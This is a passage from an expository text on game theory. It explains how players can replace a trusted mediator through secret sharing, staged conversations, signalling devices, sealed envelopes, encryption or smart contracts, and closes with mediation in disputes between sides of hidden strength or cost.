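|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type (1 + 3j)** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Step (1 + 2j)** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Recommendation (2 + 5j)** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

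The recommendation is 2, which stands for z, but no player knows this yet. Multiplication takes more work. The products of the shares lie on a parabola, so the players must exchange more messages to get back to a line without revealing anything. Once they can add and multiply, they can compute any rule with finitely many inputs and outputs, including any mediator's table.

### The protocol step by step

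*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) turns these operations into a four-phase protocol, adapted from one that Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published in 1988. In the advice game with two bystanders, the protocol works as follows.

1. The sender splits their type into shares. Every player also draws 0, 1 or 2 at random and splits that number into shares. If someone refuses, the others use a default type and the number 0.
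2. The players use their shares to compute the sum of the four random numbers and its remainder after division by 3. The step is 1 if the remainder is 2. They then add the step to the type. Everyone now has a share of the recommendation, but nobody knows the type, the step or the result.
3. Each player privately sends the receiver their share of the recommendation.
4. The receiver looks for three shares that lie on one line, works out the recommendation and plays it.

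In a game where several players act, the group computes shares of every player's recommendation and sends each player only the shares of that player's own recommendation. If the players choose a suitable range for the random numbers, they can reproduce any mediator whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

Nobody can gain by cheating alone. Sharing a false type has the same effect as lying to the mediator, which gains a player nothing in a communication equilibrium. Choosing a "random" number deliberately has no effect, as in any jointly controlled lottery. A false share in the third phase doesn't mislead the receiver. If the sender sends 6 instead of 0, the other shares, 5, 3 and 1, still lie on the line 2 + 5j, and a false share can't lie on a line with two true ones. With only three players, the receiver would have their own share and two others that gave different answers, and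 could not tell who had lied.

A player might also hand out shares that don't all lie on one line, so the protocol uses *verifiable* secret sharing, which checks that the shares are consistent without revealing the secret. Nobody learns the sender's type, whereas a real mediator would.

### Groups that cheat together

The protocol fails if the sender and a bystander work together. Suppose the sender and bystander 3 pool their shares of the recommendation, 0 and 3. They can work out that the recommendation is z and that the receiver's own share is 5. Type B would prefer y, which counts as 1. The line 1 + 2j, which encodes y, also passes through the receiver's share, so they send the shares 3 and 0 from that line instead. The receiver sees that all three shares lie on one line and plays y.

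An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k players can deviate together in a way that benefits all of them. In one of Geffner and Halpern's examples, each of n players chooses 0 or 1. Everyone gets 0 if at most one player chooses 1. If two or more do, they each get 1 and the others lose 1. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 2-resilient, because any two players could gain by switching together. A protocol that replaces the mediator can avoid giving groups new opportunities to cheat, but it cannot prevent this deviation, because the group could make the same one with a mediator.

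In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proved that n players can replace the mediator in any k-resilient Nash equilibrium if n is greater than 3k. Seven players are therefore enough to protect against two who deviate together. In that case, any three true shares reveal a secret, and a player waits for five shares that agree. At most two of the five can be false, so at least three are true and determine the correct secret.

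Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, showed that this bound is tight. If n is at most 3k, talk alone cannot reproduce some mediated equilibria unless the players can punish cheats, though it may still be enough in a particular game. The proofs draw on Byzantine agreement, a computer science problem in which players have to settle on the same message even though some of them may lie. Three players cannot always do this if one may be a liar. If player 1 says "yes" to player 2, and player 3 claims to have heard "no" from player 1, then player 2 can't tell whether player 1 or player 3 is lying.

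A punishment lowers the requirement from more than 3k players to more than 2k, provided the players know each other's payoffs and the conversation has no fixed last round. Abraham and colleagues also allow for up to t players whose aims are unknown and who might cheat however much it hurts them. The requirement then rises to more than 3k + 3t players without a punishment and more than 2k + 3t with one.

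### Threats that players would carry out

Economists first solved the problem for a single cheat, using threats. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that four or more players without private information can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. His method hides the outcome by scrambling it, which Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, illustrates with three players and three possible outcomes. Player 2 picks one of the outcomes, and player 1 applies a secret reordering that turns it into another, so neither knows the final choice. Player 1 also encodes the reordering, so player 2 can pass the coded result to player 3 without being able to read it. Player 1 gives player 3 a key that translates this result directly into player 3's own action.

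In Bárány's full protocol, two players send each message to a third. If the two versions differ, the recipient stops the conversation, the players check the record, and they hold the liar to the lowest payoff they can. They do the same to anyone who raises a false alarm.

In 1990, Forges extended this to games with private information, again for four or more players, using what she called a universal mechanism. The players receive private signals from a device that takes no input from them, and then talk. They can generate these signals themselves by Bárány's method, so they need no mediator. Forges had the players talk both before and after learning their types, but Gerardi showed that talking afterwards is enough.

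Both results use Nash equilibrium, so the threats may not be credible. Punishing a liar may hurt the punishers, and a player who notices a lie may prefer not to report it. In *Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information*, Ben-Porath (2003) therefore proposed punishing cheats by switching to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the original game, which everyone is willing to play. He required every type of every player to expect a lower payoff in that equilibrium than with the mediator. He claimed that three or more players could then reproduce the mediated outcome in sequential equilibrium, if every combination of types is possible and players can send private messages and make public announcements.

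Abraham and colleagues found an error in Ben-Porath's proof. The proof uses a conversation with a fixed maximum length, and they showed that no such conversation can work for all three-player games, because the threat of punishment eventually stops being effective. If the conversation's length is random, three players with a punishment can reproduce the mediator's outcome in Nash equilibrium. Ben-Porath corrected the proof for four or more players in 2021. Geffner and Halpern leave open whether punishments that must be credible can make fewer players sufficient than their bound requires.

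Even without the error, Ben-Porath's result would not cover the advice game with two bystanders. Type B does better without communication than with the receiver's best mediator, so the punishment would make it better off.

Gerardi made cheating pointless, so no punishment is necessary. Three players send each message to a fourth, who accepts the majority version, so one false version changes nothing. With only four players, everyone would know every message, so the method requires at least five. The final outcome depends on four random choices, and no player knows all of them. Gerardi proved that five or more players can reproduce every communication equilibrium in sequential equilibrium if every combination of types is possible and all payoffs and prior probabilities are rational numbers.

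### Four players and paranoid beliefs

Geffner and Halpern lowered Gerardi's requirement to four players and extended the result to deviations by groups. They prove that more than 3k players can reproduce any k-resilient sequential equilibrium of the game with a mediator. They also say that these outcomes are exactly the k-resilient communication equilibria. The earlier game between a decider and an informant shows that this second claim needs Gerardi's assumption that every combination of types is possible.

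The difficulty is what players believe after receiving inconsistent messages. Suppose four players each choose a number from 1 to 4. Each player gets 0 if the group chooses at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. If a mediator assigns each player a different number, everyone gets 0, and no player can change that alone. But a player who sees inconsistent messages during the protocol might suspect that the calculation has failed and that two of the others now have the same number. That player could then hope to get 1 by choosing that number too.

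To rule this out, Geffner and Halpern give the players what they call k-paranoid beliefs. If a group of up to k players receives inappropriate messages, its members believe that the others lied to them but were honest with each other, and that the lies were random and so contain no information. They therefore expect the others to finish the calculation correctly whatever the group does, so the group has nothing to gain by deviating.

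Sequential equilibrium requires that rare mistakes could explain these beliefs. Making all mistakes equally rare is not enough, because one early lie between two other players could lead honest players to send several strange messages later, and that one lie would be more likely than several separate lies. Geffner and Halpern therefore make early lies so much rarer than late ones that a single early lie is less likely than any number of later ones. Any story in which outsiders lie to each other is then less probable than one in which the first such lie never happened and the outsiders sent the group the same strange messages by mistake.

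Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, found a different method for four players. The players run eleven versions of a protocol like Bárány's side by side: a main version, six in which a different pair never talk directly, and four in which a different player sends nothing. At the end, they check for signs of cheating. They use the main version if it shows none, and otherwise the first of the six that shows none.

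If all seven versions show signs of cheating, the players disclose the messages they sent and received in each. The cheat's account must conflict with the accounts of at least two other players, because for each other player there is a version in which the cheat never talked to that player, and it also showed cheating. The players then follow the version in which the cheat sent nothing. The cheat expects the same payoff as before, so the method needs no punishment. An updated form of the method uses only private messages, and its equilibrium is sequential.

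*A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists* (Āzacis and Vida, 2025) shows that four or more players can replace public announcements with private messages. The speaker sends the message to three others, who each forward what they received to the other two. Each forwarder then writes the three versions in binary and takes the majority for each digit. For example, 01, 10 and 11 give 11, even though no two are the same. If the speaker sent different versions, the three forwarders still get the same answer, and if one forwarder lies, the two true versions still form the majority. Āzacis and Vida construct beliefs under which every player always expects the others to have reached the same answer. Paranoid beliefs would not work, because a forwarder who received three different versions would believe that the speaker had sent the same one to everybody.

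### Messages that arrive late

So far, every message has arrived before the next round. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the other players can't tell a silent player from one whose message is late. Geffner and Halpern show that players can then replace the mediator if n is greater than 4k. With five players and one possible cheat, one honest share may be late and another share may be false, which leaves the three true shares needed for a reliable answer. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved that this bound is also tight in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*.

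Delays also limit what the mediator can do. A mediator who has not received a report can't assume a default type, because the report may still be on its way. Players may therefore withhold their types unless the others can punish them, for example by playing a bad equilibrium if no recommendation ever arrives. The outcome may also depend on the order in which messages arrive. If a mediator rewarded whoever's message came first, players might gain by sending two messages.

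### A mediator who speaks only in public

Groups too small for these protocols may still be able to use a simpler mediator. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, showed that a mediator needs only to collect one private message from each player and then make a single public announcement according to a fixed table, without randomising or sending private recommendations.

In Chicken, the best correlated equilibrium for the two drivers has both give way half the time and only one give way the other half. To reproduce it, each driver secretly picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and sends it to a machine. The machine announces "black" or "white" as follows.

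| Row driver's number | Column driver picks 1 | Picks 2 | Picks 3 | Picks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | black | black | black | white |
| **2** | black | black | white | black |
| **3** | black | white | white | white |
| **4** | white | black | white | white |

The announcement is public, but each driver needs their own secret number to interpret it. A driver who picked 1 or 2 gives way on "black" and dares on "white", and a driver who picked 3 or 4 does the opposite. Suppose the row driver picked 1 and hears "black". The column driver must have picked 1, 2 or 3, and so gives way with probability 2/3. The row driver would draw the same conclusion from a private recommendation to give way. Whichever number a driver picks, the four possible outcomes are the same, so nobody gains by choosing it on purpose.

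If players have types, they report them along with their numbers, and the machine uses a different table for each combination of types. Lehrer and Sorin proved that this method can reproduce every communication equilibrium with rational probabilities, for any number of players. The machine still receives everyone's type, and the proof covers only cheating by one player at a time. Lehrer and Sorin compare the arrangement to an election, in which each voter knows their own vote and the public result.

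### What to check before doing without a mediator

The table lists what players can reproduce by talking alone. A deviating group can have up to k members, and results that do not mention k protect against a single deviating player. In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala add a case in which three players are enough because all three always have the same information.

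| Players | Source | Main conditions | What talk can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 or more** | Heller and colleagues | All players always have the same information | All communication equilibrium payoffs |
| **4 or more** | Bárány | No private types, a record that players can check | Correlated equilibria, in Nash equilibrium |
| **4 or more** | Forges | A record that players can check | Communication equilibria, in Nash equilibrium |
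| **4 or more** | Ben-Porath, corrected | A Bayes-Nash equilibrium that is worse for every type | Communication equilibria, in sequential equilibrium |
| **5 or more** | Gerardi | Every combination of types is possible | Communication equilibria, in sequential equilibrium |
| **More than 2k** | Abraham and colleagues | A punishment, known payoffs, no fixed last round | k-resilient Nash equilibria with a mediator |
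| **More than 3k** | Geffner and Halpern | Messages arrive on time | k-resilient sequential equilibria with a mediator |
| **More than 4k** | Geffner and Halpern | Messages all arrive eventually | k-resilient sequential equilibria with a mediator |

Most of these protocols need private channels. If the receiver in the advice game overheard one other player's share of the sender's type, the receiver would learn the type. The messages would look normal, but the players' actions would change. The receiver should play y half the time, but would never play y knowing the type. Once type B realised this and stopped being honest, the receiver would always play y.

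Who is using each channel also matters, because one person on the internet may control several accounts, and the protocol then has to treat those accounts as a group.

Missing shares, or results that depend on whose messages were slow, can indicate that the players lack a common clock. Timing matters most when players announce numbers openly to draw a lottery, because whoever speaks last can choose the result. A lottery that keeps favouring the player who answers last is suspect. Secret sharing removes this advantage, since a late player can learn nothing about the others' numbers from the shares they have seen.

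If a protocol relies on a punishment, the punishment must be worse than the mediated outcome for every type, and the players must be willing to carry it out. A punishment that some types prefer would make conversations break down more often when those types are present. If the players are unwilling to punish, the record may contain contradictory messages that nobody reported.

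## Replacing the mediator when there are only two players

Two players cannot replace the mediator by sharing secrets in this way, because each hears every message the other sends. They therefore cannot use conversation to give one player a recommendation that is hidden from the other.

If the players have no types, this limits talk severely. Each message depends on the conversation so far and on the sender's own private coin tosses. The conversation may rule out some outcomes of each player's tosses, but it cannot link the outcomes that remain. When the talk ends, the players therefore act independently, knowing the same conversation, and each action must be a best response to the other player's strategy. Their play is then a Nash equilibrium, and the conversation only selects which one. Their expected payoffs are therefore an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs. In Chicken, this means the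 drivers cannot get 5 each by talking, just as they could not with a public signal.

Players with types can sometimes do more, because talk can pass on information about the types. In the advice game, however, even a conversation with no deadline achieves nothing. This follows from Aumann and Hart's description of long cheap talk. Let μ be the receiver's belief that the sender is type A, and let a and b be the payoffs that types A and B expect at some point in the conversation. Consider the two expressions

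max(μ − 1/3, 0) · max(4 − a − 2b, 0) and max(2/3 − μ, 0) · max(a + b − 2, 0).

A revealing message changes μ but not a or b, and a lottery changes a and b but not μ. Neither can lower the average value of either expression, because both expressions are convex in μ for given payoffs and convex in the payoffs for given μ. Both are also zero wherever talk can stop. For example, if μ is above 2/3, the receiver plays x, so a is 2 and b is 1. (If the receiver has ruled out a type, its payoff here is what it could have got by talking differently.)

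Both expressions must therefore be zero at the start, where μ is 1/2, so a + 2b is at least 4 and a + b is at most 2. Type B can never get more than 2, so a must be 0 and b must be 2, as under silence. Type B gets 2 only if the receiver always plays y against it. The receiver could then play another action only after recognising type A, in which case it would play x and give type A more than the 0 it must get. So the receiver always plays y and gets 2, compared with 2.5 from the best mediator.

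### Private signals and a single message

A device that sends private signals without knowing the sender's type does not help in the advice game either, if the players cannot talk. But such signals followed by a single message from the sender can replace the mediator completely.

Before the sender speaks, the device tosses a coin to decide which type to call "left" and which "right", and reveals the labels only to the sender. For each type, it draws a recommendation from the table of the receiver's best mediator. It counts x, y and z as 0, 1 and 2, adds a random key of 0, 1 or 2 to each recommendation, and subtracts 3 if the result is above 2. The sender gets the results and the receiver gets the keys. For example, the signals might be as follows.

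| | Left (type B) | Right (type A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation, which neither player sees** | 1 (y) | 0 (x) |
| **Key, for the receiver** | 2 | 1 |
| **Coded recommendation, for the sender** | 0 | 1 |

A sender of type B says "left, 0". The receiver subtracts the key for "left", gets −2, which counts as 1, and plays y.

The sender learns nothing about the recommendation, because the coded number is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever the recommendation is. The receiver cannot tell which type is called "left", so it learns only what the recommendation reveals. A sender who uses the other type's name and number gets the same result as if it had lied to the mediator. The sender could also change the number, but no change gives either type more than the 4/3 it expects from honesty.

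In other games, the sender might gain by changing the number. The device can prevent this by giving the sender a check code for each coded recommendation. The receiver has a list of the correct codes for all possible numbers. The sender knows only the codes for the numbers they were given, so they would have to guess the code for any other number.

Forges proved the underlying result in *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* (1985). She studied an indefinitely repeated game between two players, only one of whom is informed. A single device that takes no input from the players and has finitely many signals can support every equilibrium payoff they could reach with any communication device. Vida and Forges note that the result carries over to a single decision after one round of talk. They also note that Andreas Blume proved a similar result in 2010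 for Crawford and Sobel's model, where talk with a deadline often falls short of the best mediator.

### A secret in two halves

When both players have information and both act, one may learn what they need and then stop cooperating. Vida and Forges illustrate the problem with a game in which each player holds a random digit, 0 or 1. The right action is 0 if the digits are equal and 1 if they differ, so neither player can work it out alone.

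| | Other player is right | Other player is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 3, 3 | 6, −2 |
| **Wrong** | −2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The players would like to share their digits and get 3 each, but each would prefer to be the only one who is right. If a mediator collected the digits and recommended the matching action, a player could lie, do the opposite of the recommendation, and get 6.

Vida and Forges therefore give each digit a password, chosen at random from four possibilities. A player knows the password for their own digit but not for the digit they don't have. The other player knows both passwords, so they can check a claim. The mediator asks each player for everything they know. If the passwords are correct, the mediator recommends the right action to both players. Otherwise, the mediator tosses a separate coin for each player's recommendation.

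A player who lies about their digit guesses the password with probability 1/4 and gets 6. If the guess is wrong, the recommendations are random and the liar expects the average of the four payoffs in the table, which is 1.75. The expected payoff from lying is therefore

1/4 × 6 + 3/4 × 1.75 = 2.8125,

which is less than the 3 from honesty. With only three possible passwords, it would be about 3.17, and lying would pay.

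If the players exchange digits and passwords directly, a liar will probably be caught, but only after hearing the other player's digit and learning the right action. That action pays the liar 3 if the other player is also right and 6 if the other player is wrong, so the other player cannot hold the liar below 3. The mediator can deter lies by checking the passwords before telling either player anything.

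### Why a fixed last round fails

Talking in small steps does not solve this problem if the conversation has a fixed last round. Both players get 3 on average only if both always choose the right action, since every other combination of actions gives them less than 6 in total. So both must know the right action by the end of the conversation.

There is an earliest round by which both players are always sure to know the right action. Before that round, there must be some chance that one player, say player 1, does not know it and needs player 2's message. Player 2 can send a random message in that round instead of the correct one. Because the two speak at the same moment, player 2 still hears player 1's message and can work out the right action as if player 2 had been honest. Player 2 is then always right, never gets less than 3, and gets 6 whenever the random message leads player 1 to the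 wrong action.

This argument applies to any fixed number of rounds, even if the players receive private signals before they talk. The deviation is safe because player 2 knows which message is the last one that matters.

### The hidden decisive round

Vida and Forges get round this by hiding when the useful exchange takes place. They prove that two players can reproduce a communication equilibrium of any finite Bayesian game by receiving private signals unrelated to their types and then talking. The conversation has no fixed last round but is certain to end.

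Their theorem requires the equilibrium payoffs to be strictly interim individually rational, so each player must have a punishment that holds every type of the other player below that type's equilibrium payoff. Every communication equilibrium satisfies the weak version of this condition, which allows equality, so the theorem excludes only borderline cases. In the secret-sharing game, a player who does not know the secret can be held to 1.75, well below 3, by an opponent who tosses a coin.

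Before the players talk, the device secretly chooses a decisive round. From the second round onwards, each round is decisive with probability z if no earlier round was. The device also prepares recommendations for every round and every combination of types. It draws them from the mediator's table for the decisive round and picks actions at random for the others.

1. In the first round, the players tell each other their types in disguise. The device has given each player a private random renaming of their own types, like "left" and "right" above, so neither learns anything about the other's type. The two disguised types tell them which of the prepared recommendations to use.
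2. In each later round, each player sends the *other* player's recommendation in code. The device has given the coded recommendation to the player who sends it and the key to the player who will use it.
3. Each player also sends a tag. The device has chosen the tags so that they match only in the decisive round, but a player cannot tell whether they match until the other player's tag arrives. Check codes protect both the tags and the recommendations.
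4. If a check code is wrong, the player who notices it stops the conversation and punishes the other. If the codes are correct and the tags differ, they go on to the next round. If the tags match, each player decodes their recommendation and plays it.

As in the protocols for larger groups, a player gains nothing by giving a false type or by disobeying at the end, because either deviation has the same effect as it would with the mediator. A player can also tamper with a later message, but must do so without knowing whether that round is decisive. Usually it isn't, in which case the player has learned nothing and the punishment still works.

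In the secret-sharing game, if there are M possible check codes, a player who tampers with a message expects at most

(1 − 1/M) · [6z + 1.75(1 − z)] + 6/M.

The first part covers being caught, whether in a decisive round or any other, and the second covers guessing the check code. With 1,000 codes and a z of 1/4, the total is about 2.82, less than 3, and an honest conversation lasts five rounds on average.

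If the players can punish a cheat effectively no matter what the cheat has learned, they don't need to hide the decisive round. They can exchange disguised types in one round and recommendations in the next. If the punishments described above would not be credible, the players can use Ben-Porath's remedy of switching to a worse Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium can differ depending on which player is being punished.

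The revelation principle implies that players can never achieve more with signals and talk than with a mediator. Apart from the borderline cases, the payoffs that two players can reach with signals and talk are therefore the communication equilibrium payoffs. This set is much easier to compute than the one Aumann and Hart described for talk alone.

### One trusted device for another

Vida and Forges raise the obvious objection that their result replaces one mediator with another. They answer that the signalling device receives no information from the players, whereas the mediator in a communication equilibrium is told every player's type. The device can send its signals before the players learn their types, so a firm that would never send its cost figures to a pricing service could still use signals from one.

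The players' types stay private only if whoever runs the device can't hear the conversation. Anyone who knew how the device had renamed the types and overheard the first round could work out both players' types. The players must also trust that the device won't show either of them the other's signals. In the secret-sharing game, a player who knew when the decisive round was coming could behave honestly until then and tamper with that round's message. The other player would notice too late for punishment to work.

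The device also has more to prepare than a mediator. In the secret-sharing game, each player's type is a digit and three passwords, which gives 128 possible types per player and 16,384 combinations. The device needs recommendations, keys and check codes for every combination in every round the players might reach, although it can send these signals one round at a time. A mediator needs only two reports and one draw. Replacing the mediator with the device is therefore worthwhile for players who mainly worry about disclosing their information, but it does little for players who doubt that any third party would follow the agreed rules.

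### Envelopes and ballot boxes

Two players can do without a third party if they can hide information from themselves. The drivers in Chicken, for example, could use sealed envelopes. The row driver writes out the three combinations of moves that the mediator might recommend, puts each driver's part in a separate envelope, and shuffles the three pairs. The envelopes look identical except that each says whose move is inside. The column driver picks a pair while the row driver looks away, hands over the row driver's envelope and keeps the other. They then burn the other four together, unopened. The row driver doesn't know which pair was picked, and the column driver doesn't see what is in the row driver's envelope, so each learns only their own move.

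The row driver could cheat by writing "give way" on all the column driver's cards. To guard against this, the row driver can prepare 100 sets of cards, and the column driver can open 99 to check them and use the last. A single false set then goes undetected only one time in 100.

Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, proved that players using such objects can get as close as they like to a correlated equilibrium if its probabilities are rational numbers, each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs, and each expects more from it than from their worst Nash equilibrium. Players can then punish a cheat by switching to a Nash equilibrium that the cheat dislikes, and the threat is credible because the punishment is itself an equilibrium. Chicken meets these conditions, since each driver expects 5 from the mediator and 2 in their worst Nash equilibrium.

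R. Vijay Krishna (not the Vijay Krishna who worked with John Morgan) extended this approach to two players with types in *Communication in Games of Incomplete Information* (2004). His result requires the probabilities to be rational numbers and the payoffs to be better than those of a Nash equilibrium, and the communication is certain to end in finite time. Sergei Izmalkov, Matt Lepinski and Silvio Micali used envelopes and a ballot box to reproduce what a mediator does in games with types.

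Sealed envelopes let players fix a message now and release it later. Vida and Forges show that adding envelopes to their own construction reduces the conversation to four rounds, even in games like the secret-sharing game, where no fixed number of ordinary rounds is enough. After exchanging disguised types, each player prepares a numbered envelope for every possible decisive round. The players then exchange all their tags at once to learn which number is decisive. By then the envelopes are sealed, so neither player can change what is inside the decisive one. Next they open all the other envelopes and check the codes. If everything is in order, they open the two that remain.

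### Encryption instead of envelopes

Players who are far apart can use encryption in place of envelopes, assuming neither has enough computing power to break it. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proved in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) that any two players can then reach the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking. Their result uses a weaker standard than Nash equilibrium, called computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. The possible gain is not exactly zero because a player could guess the secret key.

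In Chicken, their protocol works much like the envelopes.

1. The row driver shuffles the three pairs of moves, encrypts each move separately and sends the list. The row driver also proves that the list is a shuffled version of the agreed one, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
2. The column driver picks one pair at random, re-encrypts the row driver's move so that it no longer looks like any entry on the list, and sends it back with a proof that it came from there.
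3. The row driver decrypts it and learns their own move.
4. The row driver reveals all three of the column driver's moves in their shuffled order, with the random numbers used to encrypt them. The column driver looks up the move in the chosen pair and checks that it matches the encrypted version.

The column driver learns nothing from seeing all three moves, because the driver already knew that the list contained "give way" twice and "dare" once. With some optimisation, the whole exchange takes only five messages.

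The row driver learns their move first and could then break off. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player hold anyone who breaks off to the lowest payoff possible. In a correlated equilibrium, every recommendation is worth at least that much to the player who receives it, so nobody gains by breaking off. When players have types, they may learn something more valuable than their own move. In the secret-sharing game, a player who learned the secret first could stop talking, and encryption would not help the other player push the first player's payoff below 3.

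Urbano and Vila also used limits on computing power to reproduce correlated equilibria of two-player games in *Computational Complexity and Communication* (2002). In *Computationally restricted unmediated talk under incomplete information* (2004), they claimed that players with types can reach every communication equilibrium payoff in this way, as long as the numbers that describe the game are rational. Vanessa Teague criticized the 2002 paper in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (2008). According to Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, she showed that the approach was flawed.

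Hubáček and colleagues also examine whether players would carry out the punishments in Dodis and colleagues' protocol. They prove that encrypted talk can reproduce a correlated equilibrium without empty threats exactly when every recommendation gives the player an expected payoff at least as high as in their worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the worst recommendation is to give way, which has an expected payoff of 4, while a driver's worst Nash equilibrium gives 2. The threat is credible because a driver who punishes the other by daring expects 7.

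Other games do not meet this condition. For every number of actions from four up, Hubáček and colleagues construct a game in which both players prefer a certain correlated equilibrium to the only Nash equilibrium, but one recommendation is worth less than the Nash equilibrium to the player who receives it. If that player hears the recommendation first, they will break off the protocol, because the other player's only credible response is to play the Nash equilibrium.

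How much cryptography the players need depends on which payoffs they want to reach. If they cannot speak at exactly the same moment, even averaging Nash equilibria may require some cryptography, to stop the last speaker from controlling the lottery. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough for this. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen showed in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* how to do it without empty threats. To reach all the payoffs beyond these averages, such as 5 each in Chicken, the players need a stronger tool called oblivious transfer. It lets one player read one of several messages the other holds, without learning the rest or revealing which one they picked.

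### Deposits instead of secrecy

Players can do without private recommendations if they can put money at stake. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026), each player pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that neither player can alter. The contract publicly announces a combination of actions. After the players have acted, each tells the contract whether the other complied, and the contract destroys the deposit of any player reported for not complying.

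In Chicken, the contract can require both drivers to give way every time. If each driver deposits 2, one who dares gains 1 but loses the deposit, so both comply and get 6 each. That is more than the 5.25 each gets in the best correlated equilibrium that treats them alike. Each driver is willing to report honestly because their own deposit depends only on what the other reports.

For the same reason, a driver loses nothing by making a false report, and so could demand money for an honest one. Hubáček and Yeo argue that their protocol resists this extortion in a game played once if the advice always gives both players the same payoff, but they assume that the players can identify each other and take each other to court. Each player must also be able to see what the other did. The contract does not use private information, so it could not replace the mediator in the advice game.

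## How mediation fails with real people and self-interested designers

So far we have assumed that players settle on the equilibrium the mediator intended, and that the mediator is neutral and follows the announced rule. In laboratory experiments, people had to find the equilibrium themselves and often didn't. Outside the laboratory, the mediator may not want to follow the rule, or one of the players may choose the mediator.

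### A dispute between two sides of hidden strength

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, studied two sides who dispute a resource worth 1. Each side is strong with probability q and otherwise weak, and only that side knows which. If both accept a division, each gets its share. Otherwise they fight, and the resource shrinks to θ. Two sides of equal strength then get θ/2 each. A strong side that fights a weak one gets more than half of θ, or all of it in the simpler version that Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

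Suppose θ is 0.7. A strong side that faces a strong opponent with probability μ expects 0.35μ + 0.7(1 − μ) from fighting. An equal split gives it 0.5, so it accepts only if μ is at least 4/7. If q is 4/7 or more, both sides will accept an equal split without communication. The problem arises when strong sides are rarer than that.

A mediator who wants peace hears each side's report in private, then either proposes a division or refuses to mediate, in which case the sides fight. If q is 1/2, the most peaceful rule is the following.

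| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| **Both weak** | Equal split |
| **One strong, one weak** | 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise an equal split |
| **Both strong** | Equal split with probability 1/2, otherwise refuses to mediate |

The mediator's refusals remove a weak side's incentive to claim to be strong. An honest weak side gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.375 on average against a strong one, so it expects 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.625 on average against a weak opponent but only 0.25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator refuses and it loses the fight. Its expected payoff is still 0.4375.

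The mediator can also hide the opponent's strength. A strong side is offered an equal split against a strong opponent with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and against a weak one with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. Given such an offer, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7, and the strong side is just willing to accept. The two sides fight only if both are strong and the mediator proposes no split, so the probability of peace is 0.875.

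If the two sides reported openly to each other, a strong side would always know when its opponent was weak, and would insist on 0.7. Weak sides would then be more tempted to claim to be strong, and to deter them from lying, two strong sides would have to fight four times in five instead of half the time. The probability of peace would be 0.8.

The mediator can hide a weak opponent only if strong opponents sometimes lead to the same offer. If q is below 2θ − 1, which is 0.4 here, a side that claims to be strong will usually meet a weak opponent. Weak sides are then so tempted to claim strength that the mediator has to make no offer when both sides report being strong. An equal split would therefore reveal that the opponent was weak, and open talk does just as well as mediation. Mediation beats talk when q lies between 2θ − 1 and (2θ − 1)/θ, or between 0.4 and 0.57 here. Talk in this comparison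 means a single exchange of messages followed by a public lottery. Simulations by Hörner and colleagues suggest that a second exchange would not help, but they have no proof for longer conversations.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a binding decision was worth much more to the receiver than a mediator's advice. But Hörner and colleagues proved that in their model, a mediator always achieves the same probability of peace as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement. For example, an arbitrator would give a strong side 0.625 against a weak one. A strong side that was free to refuse would recognise from this offer that its opponent was weak, and would fight for 0.7. The mediator instead offers 0.7 some of the time and 0.5 the rest, which also averages 0.625.

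### When the secret is the cost of fighting

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reached the opposite conclusion for disputes in which each side privately knows how much a war would cost it. They proved that a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides can achieve only what the sides could achieve by themselves.

In their example, country 1 makes a single offer to country 2, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 would win with probability p, and war would cost it 0.1. War would cost country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Country 1 can demand p + 0.1, which country 2 always accepts, or p + 0.5, which it accepts only if its costs are high. The larger demand gives country 1 p + 0.2 on average, so it makes that demand and accepts an even chance of war. Country 2 wants to avoid the larger demand, so it will claim to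 have low costs whether it is talking to country 1 or to a mediator who might pass the claim on.

According to Hörner and colleagues, the difference arises because an opponent's strength affects what a side can expect from fighting, while an opponent's costs do not. Doubt about the opponent's strength can therefore make a side more willing to settle, but the mediator gains nothing by hiding the opponent's costs.

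A mediator with independent information could prevent the war in Fey and Ramsay's example by telling country 1 what war would cost country 2. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed a data set of interstate disputes and found that mediators who had no independent information and only passed information between the sides had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

### Testing the best mediator in the laboratory

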